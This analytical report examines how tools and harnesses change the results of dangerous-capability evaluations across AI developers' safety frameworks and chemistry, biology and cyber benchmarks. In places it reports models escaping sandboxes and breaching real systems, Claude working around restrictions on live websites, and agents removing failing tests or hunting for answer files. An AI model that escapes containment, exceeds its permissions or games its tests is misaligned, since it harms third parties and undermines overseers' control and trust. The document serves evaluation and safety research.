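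Testers could also design tasks that require little coding, long-context work or instruction following. The agent could choose each tool by typing a single word, and the history would be short and the instructions plain, but the agent would still have to work out which tools to combine and in what order. If models with similar scores for those three skills still differed consistently on many such tasks, the skills would be unlikely to explain the difference.

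## What do safety frameworks and evaluators require about tools?

Whether or not orchestration is a separate ability, developers have to decide which tools to give a model when they test it for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each set out their capability thresholds in a safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter rule about harnesses than Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none.

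| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Harness used in tests | The best available | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other aids | No rule |
| Whose resources to match | The high end of what attackers could manage | Systems that people will probably build | No rule for tests, though thresholds describe the attackers |
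| Margin for later improvement | Results count as a lower bound; no figure | Alert thresholds below the critical ones; no figure | No figure |
| What prompts a new assessment | New frontier models and agents, major changes in deployment, better elicitation methods | New models, and later versions with material gains | A report every three to six months, and sooner for much more capable or riskier models |

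OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most dangerous levels.

### Which harness, and whose

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything that its assumed attacker could get out of a model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If the company plans to release a model's weights, testers should also do some further training themselves, because outsiders could do the same.

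Testers have to look for the "best" harness separately for each model, but OpenAI sets no minimum for how hard they should look. Two teams could therefore both follow the rule and report quite different scores.

Google DeepMind tries to assess the systems that people will probably build with a model, given the threat in question. Its framework also lists tool use, along with agency, reasoning and scientific understanding, as a "cross-cutting" capability that risk assessments must evaluate. Neither of the other two companies comes as close to treating tool use as a separate capability, but DeepMind's framework sets no threshold for tool use and doesn't require a separate score for it.

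OpenAI has a similar category called long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. It is a research category, so OpenAI studies it but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misaligned behavior whenever a model reaches a dangerous level in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. Orchestration could be treated the same way, as an ability that does little harm alone but makes other abilities more dangerous.

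Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. Version 3.4 of the policy has neither requirement. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises instead to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish what it finds. Anthropic may well test with excellent tools, but the policy sets no standard that outsiders can hold it to.

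Two thresholds in Anthropic's policy describe potential attackers who would have very different tools. One covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The other covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to make a new type.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test in an ordinary chat window, 45% in a popular free harness and 58% in one that skilled engineers spent a month building. If the threshold is 50%, only a well-funded team can get the model over it until someone publishes the better harness. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they have for uses such as multi-agent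 systems. A single score from the best harness doesn't show these differences, though it is the cautious choice if only one score is available.

### Thresholds that already include tools

Some of OpenAI's thresholds apply to a model together with its tools. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, when "tool-augmented", it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. In biology, a model can reach the Critical level if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, uses nearly the same wording for its highest risk tiers.

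In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access". Astra was the first model to get that designation, which does not depend on how much of the work its tools do.

The wording is also unclear about what counts as a tool. A security program that finds flaws by itself could make a mediocre model look very capable. Some limit seems necessary, because any model could cross the threshold if it were "tool-augmented" with good enough software, but OpenAI doesn't set one.

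The lower, High threshold for biology handles tools differently. It asks whether the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The people in the comparison therefore already have search engines and reference works. In symbols, the help a model gives is

$$U = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{2021 tools and model}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{2021 tools}).$$

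This is the gain from adding the model while the person's own tools stay the same, whereas tool gain is the gain from adding tools to the model. The two gains can differ. For example, a model might answer many more questions once it has a search engine and still add little to $U$, because the novice could have run the same searches.

Google DeepMind considers how much of an ability lies outside the model when weighing security measures for one threshold in its framework, which covers models that greatly speed up AI research. The company expects this acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from a model alone. It therefore considers theft of the weights somewhat less damaging, and counts this against security measures that would slow innovation. This argument is slightly risky, since a thief who can steal weights may be able to copy the workflow or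 build another.

OpenAI's list of possible safeguards suggests that it might argue a misaligned model is safe because the system's design and restricted permissions leave the model no means of doing harm. To support that claim, OpenAI would need tests with the restricted set of tools, in addition to the test with the best harness. The argument also works only where OpenAI controls the tools, because a customer who connects a model to their own software changes the permissions.

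### Room for later improvement

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do, because harnesses keep improving. This is sensible, but it means that a score below the threshold doesn't show that the model is safe, even though a score above it shows that the model has crossed it. A low score is reassuring only if it falls short of the threshold by more than better tools could plausibly add, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much that is.

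In practice, OpenAI makes a judgment. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that early results were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level, and it tightened security at once. It confirmed the designation 25 days later.

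Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical ones. These should go off early enough that a model doesn't reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The size of such a buffer depends on how often the company tests. If better harnesses and other improvements add $r$ points a month to a score, and assessments are $t$ months apart, the buffer has to be at least

$$m = r \times t.$$

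At 2 points a month, a developer that tests every six months needs a buffer of 12 points, and one that tests every three months needs 6. But this assumes steady progress, and a new tool can add 12 points in a day.

Anthropic started with a numerical buffer, a factor of six, but dropped it in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. An edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that preceded the 2026 version still allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 version relies on written arguments about risk instead. Anthropic is probably right that a specific number would have been false precision, but outsiders could easily have criticized a wrong number, and they can't easily tell whether an unstated margin has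 shrunk.

Elicitation experiments might help set the margin. The AI Security Institute notes research in which elicitation techniques, including tools, improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also thinks that testing today's models with heavy elicitation may be a way to forecast with few resources what later models will do, though it presents this as promising rather than established.

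### What prompts another test

A new harness can make an old model more dangerous even if its weights don't change. OpenAI's framework covers this case best, because it applies to any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including one used only inside the company, and to significant new features that make an earlier assessment no longer apply. OpenAI also promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess "as needed".

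Google DeepMind's triggers for a full assessment are mostly about the model. It runs one before a new model's first external release. It runs one on a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. To detect such changes, it looks at measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks after each round of further training. None of these would change if an outside programmer released a much better harness for a model already on sale. The company might still catch the problem, because it monitors its models after release and uses what it learns.

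Anthropic reviews models mainly on a schedule. Each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, so Anthropic reviews a model again after three to six months even if no one has noticed a change. The weakness is that a review need not include new tests. Anthropic must document its evaluations of each model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require it to repeat them with newer tools.

### What European rules add

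The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, distinguishes a model's ability to use tools from its access to them. The code's safety and security chapter lists tool use, including operating a computer, among the model capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It lists access to tools, including other AI models, separately as an "affordance", which is something a model's circumstances allow it to do.

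Developers who sign the Code also agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and to match the setting in which they expect people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. The first requirement resembles OpenAI's standard, and the second resembles Google DeepMind's.

The Code is voluntary, but all three companies have signed it. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy, which leaves additional legal requirements to separate documents.

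The AI Act itself mentions tools in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including consideration of its autonomy and the tools it has access to. Because the criterion considers access to tools, a developer could in principle change how its model is assessed by connecting the model to more software.

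Tool access also makes it harder to meet the Code's standards for evidence, which include external validity (results should hold in the real world) and reproducibility. An agent that searches the live web works under realistic conditions, but the web changes every day, so another tester can't repeat the run exactly. Using a saved copy of the web solves this problem but makes the test less realistic.

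### How government institutes advise testers

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol because researchers elicited capabilities in inconsistent ways and their methods often failed to transfer between models and tasks. Arranged in the order that an experiment would need them, its main steps are:

1. Choose an appropriate baseline to compare against.
2. Decide what type of analysis to run.
3. Carry out a pilot study.
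4. Keep test material from leaking into the material used to develop the method, and check how far the two differ.
5. Design the prompts and the agent scaffold, fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses external tools appropriately, and trying every prompting technique that could help.
6. Report failures as well as successes, in a shared format.

The institute counts tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet as a form of elicitation. The experiment also measures tool gain if the baseline in the first step is the model without tools, but not if the baseline already has a harness.

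The fifth step means that the tester repairs bad orchestration, much as in METR's scheme. This suits a threat model with a skilled attacker but overstates what an amateur could do, so the researcher should also keep the scores from before the repairs.

In July 2026, a wider group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators. The network's members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The guidance excludes tests of propensity and tests of agents, where tools matter most. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for advice on harness design and on agents' reliability and containment.

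Several of its practices are still useful for tool tests. Evaluators should define what they want to measure, identify any components, and either measure these separately or make sure they don't distort the result. For example, skill at using a search engine would distort a test of chemistry knowledge, but it is part of what evaluators want to measure when they test whether an agent can complete a chemistry project.

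The network also separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ, because testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. By the same reasoning, testers could give each model the harness that suits it if they wanted to measure its best performance rather than compare models under equal conditions.

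Adjusting a setup until the score rises can fit it to the test questions. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The network calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

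Agent tests often have few tasks, so this split leaves a small sample for the final score. A benchmark of 100 tasks would leave about 25. With one run per task and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 points for a single score and 28 points for the difference between two independent scores, such as one with tools and one without. A 15-point gain from tools would fall within that margin. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more, so a tester with 100 agent tasks might reasonably tune on fewer of them.

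Testers should also keep full logs of each run and read them, especially those of failed runs. A search tool that returns nothing, or a command that always times out, produces the same score of zero as an incapable model, and testers can tell these cases apart only by reading the log. The network suggests starting with small runs to catch such bugs. When there are too many logs to read, it suggests using automated scanners and having people check a sample of the scanners' work.

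Logs can also reveal the opposite problem. Agents may search online for a benchmark's answers, remove tests they are failing, or find a solution file that someone left behind. Testers treat this as cheating, but finding an answer online is also good tool selection, and an agent that did it would be useful to an attacker. Testers have to decide in advance whether such a run counts, because they can't tell from the score afterward whether it reflects cheating or good tool selection. The network advises turning off internet access where it isn't essential.

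### What developers have to publish

None of the three frameworks requires a developer to publish scores both with and without tools. OpenAI commits to releasing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each risk area and its reasons for deploying a model, though it may redact details for safety or to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include evaluations and their results for each model covered, and these may also be redacted. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may share evaluation design and results with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public.

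A developer could meet all of these commitments by reporting one score from its best setup. That score is enough to compare with a threshold, but readers can't tell from it whether next year's harness would change the result, or whether two companies' scores differ because of their models or their setups.

The network sets a higher standard for record-keeping than the companies set for publication. It wants evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact code and every relevant setting, including settings they tried and discarded, and to explain their final choice. A developer that kept such records could report tool gain with little extra work if its elicitation had included a run without tools.

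### When realistic tools make the test dangerous

Testers can't responsibly let an agent try to break into real computers, though that would be the most realistic test of its ability to do so, so they use isolated copies called sandboxes. But agents are sometimes capable enough to escape. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model (not Astra) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported the breach as one of a series of incidents in which models escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing.

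OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. On August 18, a significant number of runs were still on hold. The new rules require stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and network controls designed so that one breach isn't enough to reach the internet.

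OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs that used tools. Automated detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at each step and flag anything suspicious for more thorough checks of the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the run. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it watches, which makes long agent tests noticeably more expensive.

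Anthropic faced the same conflict. In October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Testing is still possible under these restrictions. OpenAI announced "restricted network and tool access" for its more capable models on August 7, and by September 1 it had run enough further evaluations to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. Cybersecurity may be the easiest case, because its targets are software that a tester can copy into a sandbox. Other tests are harder to run in a sandbox. One of OpenAI's existing biology evaluations tests how well a model can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online, and a supplier's website, with its staff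 and delays, is difficult to imitate. An unconvincing copy can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, and the network warns that models may then behave differently.

Removing tools also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose last year's model scored 60% with live internet access and this year's scores 60% without it. If access added 10 points, the new model is considerably more capable, but the scores show no change. A developer can correct for this by running an older model, which it already considers safe enough, with and without access. The correction is only approximate, because a more capable model may gain more from the internet than its predecessor did.

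Testing a model without internet access tends to underestimate risk, because it understates what the model could do for someone who has access. Developers also have the most reason to cut off access when a model is most capable. OpenAI's lower-bound reasoning implies that the margin should widen whenever testers remove a tool, but none of the three frameworks has a rule for this.

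## How much does tool access change results in chemistry, biology and cyber tests?

Safety frameworks leave developers to judge how much a model's score could rise with better tools. The clearest measurement comes from cybersecurity, where the same model broke into 37 of 40 simulated networks with a purpose-built toolkit and 3 of 40 with an ordinary command line. Chemistry has some older comparisons of results with and without tools. The main recent agent test in biology always gives models its tools, so it doesn't measure how much the tools help.

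### Chemistry: the first demonstrations

The *GPT-4 System Card*, published by OpenAI in March 2023, describes a test in which an outside expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a web search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a program that checked whether a supplier sold a given chemical. By chaining these tools, GPT-4 found compounds that resembled a leukemia drug and were on sale. The drug was a harmless stand-in, but OpenAI worried that someone could start from a dangerous compound instead.

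The tools gave GPT-4 information it couldn't have had from training, such as what a supplier currently stocked. But the card describes only one example, with no success rate and no run without tools for comparison. The tester had also already picked out the few tools the job required.

ChemCrow, which Bran, Cox and colleagues introduced later in 2023, gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools that had grown to 18 by the published version. ChemCrow planned how to make an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a robotic laboratory carried out the plans. The researchers also gave the same chemistry tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without the tools. Expert chemists graded both sets of answers and preferred ChemCrow's overall. GPT-4 alone did well mainly on familiar molecules, where it could rely on memory.

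This comparison measures tool gain on a small set of tasks that the system's builders chose. The result also depended on the grader. When the researchers had GPT-4 mark the answers, it tended to give higher marks to those written without tools, which were fluent but often wrong about the chemistry. A tester who relied on these grades would have concluded that the tools made the model worse.

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described a similar system, Coscientist, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). They asked several models, some with web search and some without, how to make seven common compounds, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4 with search scored highest overall, but below some models without search on two very common compounds. Coscientist also wrote code for laboratory equipment and ran two standard types of reaction, while people moved the plates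 between machines.

The Coscientist study measures how much web search changes results, but for the laboratory work it reports only the combined system's results. None of these three projects measures orchestration separately, because none compared GPT-4's choice of tools with a fixed procedure that used the same tools.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2025 that frontier models beat expert baselines on a variety of chemistry and biology tests. A current model may have learned in training much of what ChemCrow had to look up, in which case the same tools would add less today. It would still need a tool to check what a supplier has in stock this week.

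### Biology: agents with laboratory software

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent can disguise such pieces to get them past the checks that suppliers run on orders. In the third task, the agent writes a program that makes a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA.

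Every agent could use Python and a command line. Agents also had web search on two of the tasks and, on the robot task, a simulator for testing their programs. For comparison, the researchers recruited people with a biology PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python. These experts had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Experts' average | Agents' scores | Models that refused at least half the time |
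|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

The scores leave out refusals. On Screening Evasion, the most hazardous task, three of the newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) refused every time, so their ability on it is unknown. The agents that attempted it usually scored lower on it than on the other tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because it has no published method, whereas the robot's programming commands and the standard way of joining DNA are well documented. That seems plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

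All the agents outperformed the median expert, but some of the gap may come from the experts' lack of suitable tools. The benchmark asked for a Python script, while someone designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Several of the experts made coding errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better comparison would let people use their usual tools.

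ABC-Bench reports results only for the model and its tools combined. A tester could learn more by removing one tool at a time. For example, a model can write a robot program without a simulator, so running the task with and without the simulator would measure how much the simulator contributes.

A test in a real lab suggests what the result might be. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a standard DNA assembly kit, photographs of a laboratory robot's deck and the positions of the materials. The assistant ran the model's program on the robot, returned any error messages, and let the model correct its work. All three attempts produced the right DNA. Most of the errors were wrong equipment names, which the model fixed after seeing the error message once.

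The success rate was higher than in the software-only test. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents in that test didn't always check their programs thoroughly, even though they had the simulator. In the laboratory, the assistant made sure every program was checked. If they are right, the problem was tool selection, and probably propensity, since the model could use an error message well when shown one. But the evidence comes from three runs on a different robot, and the researchers didn't test the explanation separately.

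### Cybersecurity: letting the agent give higher-level orders

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) varied how detailed an agent's commands had to be. They built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers, each with known security flaws and no defenders. In one setup, the model typed commands into an ordinary command line, using a prompt the researchers had written with a security expert. In the other, the model used Incalmo, a toolkit that accepts five broad orders, such as scanning a network or copying out data, and turns each into the necessary commands. Incalmo also records what the agent has found and which computers it controls.

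With Claude Sonnet 4, the Incalmo toolkit raised the number of successful networks from 3 with the command line to 37. A network counts as a success if the agent reaches at least one target, such as a sensitive database, in any of five runs. This rule is lenient, but the gap remains if success is required in all five runs. The model met that stricter rule on 28 networks with Incalmo and on none with the command line. With Incalmo, it also succeeded in one to four runs on nine more networks, so between 149 and 176 of its 200 runs succeeded. With the command line, it succeeded in one to four runs on each of three networks, for a total of 3 to 12. Incalmo therefore raised the success rate per run by between 68.5 and 86.5 percentage points.

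This is a tool gain over an agent that already had a full set of ordinary security programs. It also combines several changes, because Incalmo supplies better actions, a memory and a different prompt. Singer and colleagues separated some of these on ten of the networks:

| What the model had | Models | Successful networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Ten, including small ones | 6 to 9 of 10 for each model |
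| Incalmo without its record-keeping services | Several | 1 to 5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
| Record-keeping and 19 small actions, but no broad orders | Ten | 0 of 10 for every model |

The last row comes closest to isolating orchestration. The 19 small actions mirror the library that Incalmo uses to carry out the broad orders. The models had working actions and good records but had to combine the actions themselves, and none succeeded. This suggests that chaining many small steps was a large part of the difficulty. But the limited set of actions may also have ruled out routes that a command line allows, since Sonnet 4 with a command line had at least partial success on two of the same ten networks. Needing more steps also made the models more likely to run out of time.

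Incalmo improves results largely by doing some of the orchestration for the model. The model gives a broad order, and ordinary code picks the commands and runs them in sequence. When further copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the code for all five kinds of order, the system failed on all three networks tested. When they replaced it for only one kind, the system could still succeed, depending on which kind it was.

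The model's contribution is harder to estimate. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an established program for testing defenses, but it made little progress. Caldera has more than 1,000 actions and follows fixed strategies without a language model. So neither a large set of tools with simple rules nor a model with a command line was enough. A better comparison would be a simple script that issued Incalmo's five orders. Since GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 could succeed with Incalmo, the choices left to the model may not have been very demanding, and a script might have done fairly well.

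Some orchestration failures remained even with the toolkit. The model sometimes reached one target and stopped, although it could have queried Incalmo for other routes. The agent obtained every target on only 9 of the 40 networks.

The size of the gain is specific to these models and networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says in its summary of an earlier run that the researchers built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind. Newer models also need the toolkit less on some of the networks. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (January 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of them with only standard, open-source tools.

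Incalmo is a real example of how a better harness can bring out a hidden ability. A tester who gave Haiku 3.5 only a command line would have seen it fail almost completely, and might have concluded that it was far from being able to attack a network of dozens of computers. Haiku 3.5 needed a program that other people could write without changing the model.

### Multi-step exercises in 2026

More recent tests are harder, but most vary the model and keep the tools the same. AISI runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

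These results are for combined systems, though AISI does vary one resource, the number of tokens an agent may use. In its separate, shorter cyber tasks, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness, and it says both choices understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they can manage. On the ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected more to help further, especially for recent models.

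A token cap like this would also affect a measurement of tool gain, because tools often return long outputs that count toward the cap. A useful tool with long outputs might appear to add nothing under a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a lot under a cap of 100 million.

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the totals at 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost \$168, compared with 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra.

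The models built or repaired some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is the most direct sign here of tool building in a dangerous capability evaluation, but it doesn't show how much the tools helped. The small model in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment built more than a hundred tools with little or no benefit. To measure how much tool building helped on Zero Energy, AISI would need matched runs in which the agent could use the supplied programs but not make new ones.

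Success rates wouldn't show the effect of tools in that experiment if the agent still succeeded in every run. Extra tools can't raise the score of a model that already solves a range in 12 of 12 runs, but they may let it finish faster or at lower cost. Testers could then report the gain from tools in hours or dollars. Those figures also matter for risk, because an attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders less time to notice it than one that takes 43.

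Outside testers have found similar jumps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on its multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The scenarios require planning and recovery from failed steps, skills close to orchestration. But GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on single, well-defined tasks, solving 20 of 22 at least once, so the improvement wasn't confined to long chains. In a third set, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real systems, success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%. All of these figures measure the model and its tools together.

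*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives more researchers a way to run such tests. It has eight open ranges with 156 internal computers, plus 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. It compares six AI systems under matched prompts and budgets, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't separate the effects of each system's model from those of its tools. Since the ranges are open, other researchers could add runs with fewer tools.

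Directly comparing agents' cyber results with and without live internet access would now be difficult to do safely. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming them.

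Simulated tools are safer, and an international group of government institutes used them to test agents for fraud and leaks of private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that only imitate actions such as sending money. Tool skill can affect the safety scores, because on harmless but ambiguous requests an agent fails if it either does something potentially harmful or can't operate the tools. Two agents could therefore have the same safety score for very different reasons. This too is a test of the combined system. Seah and colleagues say they were mainly interested in testing methods rather than the scores.

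### Tool gain is not uplift

Uplift is the advantage a person gains from an AI over other resources such as search engines, manuals and ordinary software. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on uplift. Tool gain is how much tools improve the agent's results.

These invented cases show how far apart the two can be:

| Task | AI without tools | AI with tools | Tool gain | Person with ordinary resources | Person with AI and its tools | Uplift |
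|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding published facts | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 78% | 82% | 4 points |
| Attacking a test network | 2% | 70% | 68 points | 3% | 70% | 67 points |
| Working out why an experiment failed | 60% | 62% | 2 points | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

In the first case, the person does nearly as well without the AI. In the second, the person couldn't have operated the attack software, so almost all of what the agent gains from tools counts as uplift. In the third, tools make little difference because the AI's advice comes from what it learned in training. A person using the AI also does worse there than the AI alone, perhaps because they reject some of its correct advice.

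Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing three conditions: people alone with ordinary resources, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They express uplift as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}},$$

and compare the combination with the better of its two parts using a second ratio,

$$S = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})}.$$

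In the network example, $U$ is about 23 and $S$ is 1, so the agent makes the person far more dangerous, but the person adds nothing to what the agent does by itself. To measure tool gain, which these three conditions don't capture, evaluators could run the AI-alone condition twice, with and without its tools. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying the AI's tools and harness where possible, because uplift may depend on them.

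The ratio $U$ is 5 for both a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100%, although the second adds 20 times as many successes. If nobody in the group without AI succeeds, $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible, but in a small study it could also be chance. If none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

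ABC-Bench tested experts and agents separately but didn't test people working with agents, so its results can't show uplift. Its human participants were also experts, whereas many biological threat models are about people with little training.

Uplift studies in biology have had mixed results. CSIS cites one in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model as well as the internet. Their success rate rose by a smaller factor, which depends on how many people succeeded with the internet alone. If 10% did, the rate would rise to about 34%. If half did, it would rise to about 82%.

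CSIS also cites a trial in which 153 people did physical laboratory work. Access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the stages of the work. The two results are compatible because writing a good protocol doesn't require carrying it out.

But a trial of 153 people could easily miss a meaningful effect. If half of them had AI and 5% of the others completed every stage, the trial would probably detect a fivefold improvement but miss a tripling about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They add that a finding of "no significant difference" shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless a further test rules out effects large enough to worry about. The models in this trial are also well behind today's.

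### Knowledge, execution and physical work

In the early chemistry systems, tools mostly supplied knowledge the models lacked. The gain from this tends to shrink as models learn more, and it often adds little uplift. It should last longer for information that changes or was never public, such as a catalog or the contents of a company's network.

In cybersecurity, the largest measured gain came from reliable execution. The models that failed with a command line already knew a good deal about hacking, but Singer and colleagues found that they pursued irrelevant steps, typed commands incorrectly and lost track as their records grew. With the best-performing prior setup, the models they compared completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary steps. Incalmo helped by carrying out the steps reliably, though later models have needed it less. A person who can't run the software benefits from the execution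 as well as the advice, so this kind of gain is more likely to become uplift.

The robot task in biology was similar in some ways, since the model knew what to do and mainly needed a way to catch its mistakes. But a person still had to load the materials and tell the model where they were, and the kit was a standard product with clear instructions. So results on that task are a poor guide to laboratory work that depends on practiced manual skill or unfamiliar materials.

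Physical work limits even expert teams with specialized AI. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models produced designs that people might never have found, but the researchers needed a laboratory to learn which ones worked. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked.

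CSIS considers nuclear weapons the most physically constrained of the areas it covers. An AI with excellent simulation software might help a state that already has facilities and trained staff, but an individual would still lack enriched uranium. A test that measured only how much the software improved the AI's calculations would show the same gain in both cases.

Hacking has no comparable physical stage, so a simulated attack can cover nearly the whole task. The simulations mainly leave out active defenders. Incalmo's networks and AISI's earlier ranges had none, so an agent could make mistakes there that might soon get it noticed on a real network. Zero Energy partly addresses this with stronger security controls, and AISI said in May that it planned to add active defenses to its evaluations.

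## Should dangerous capability evaluations report orchestration separately?

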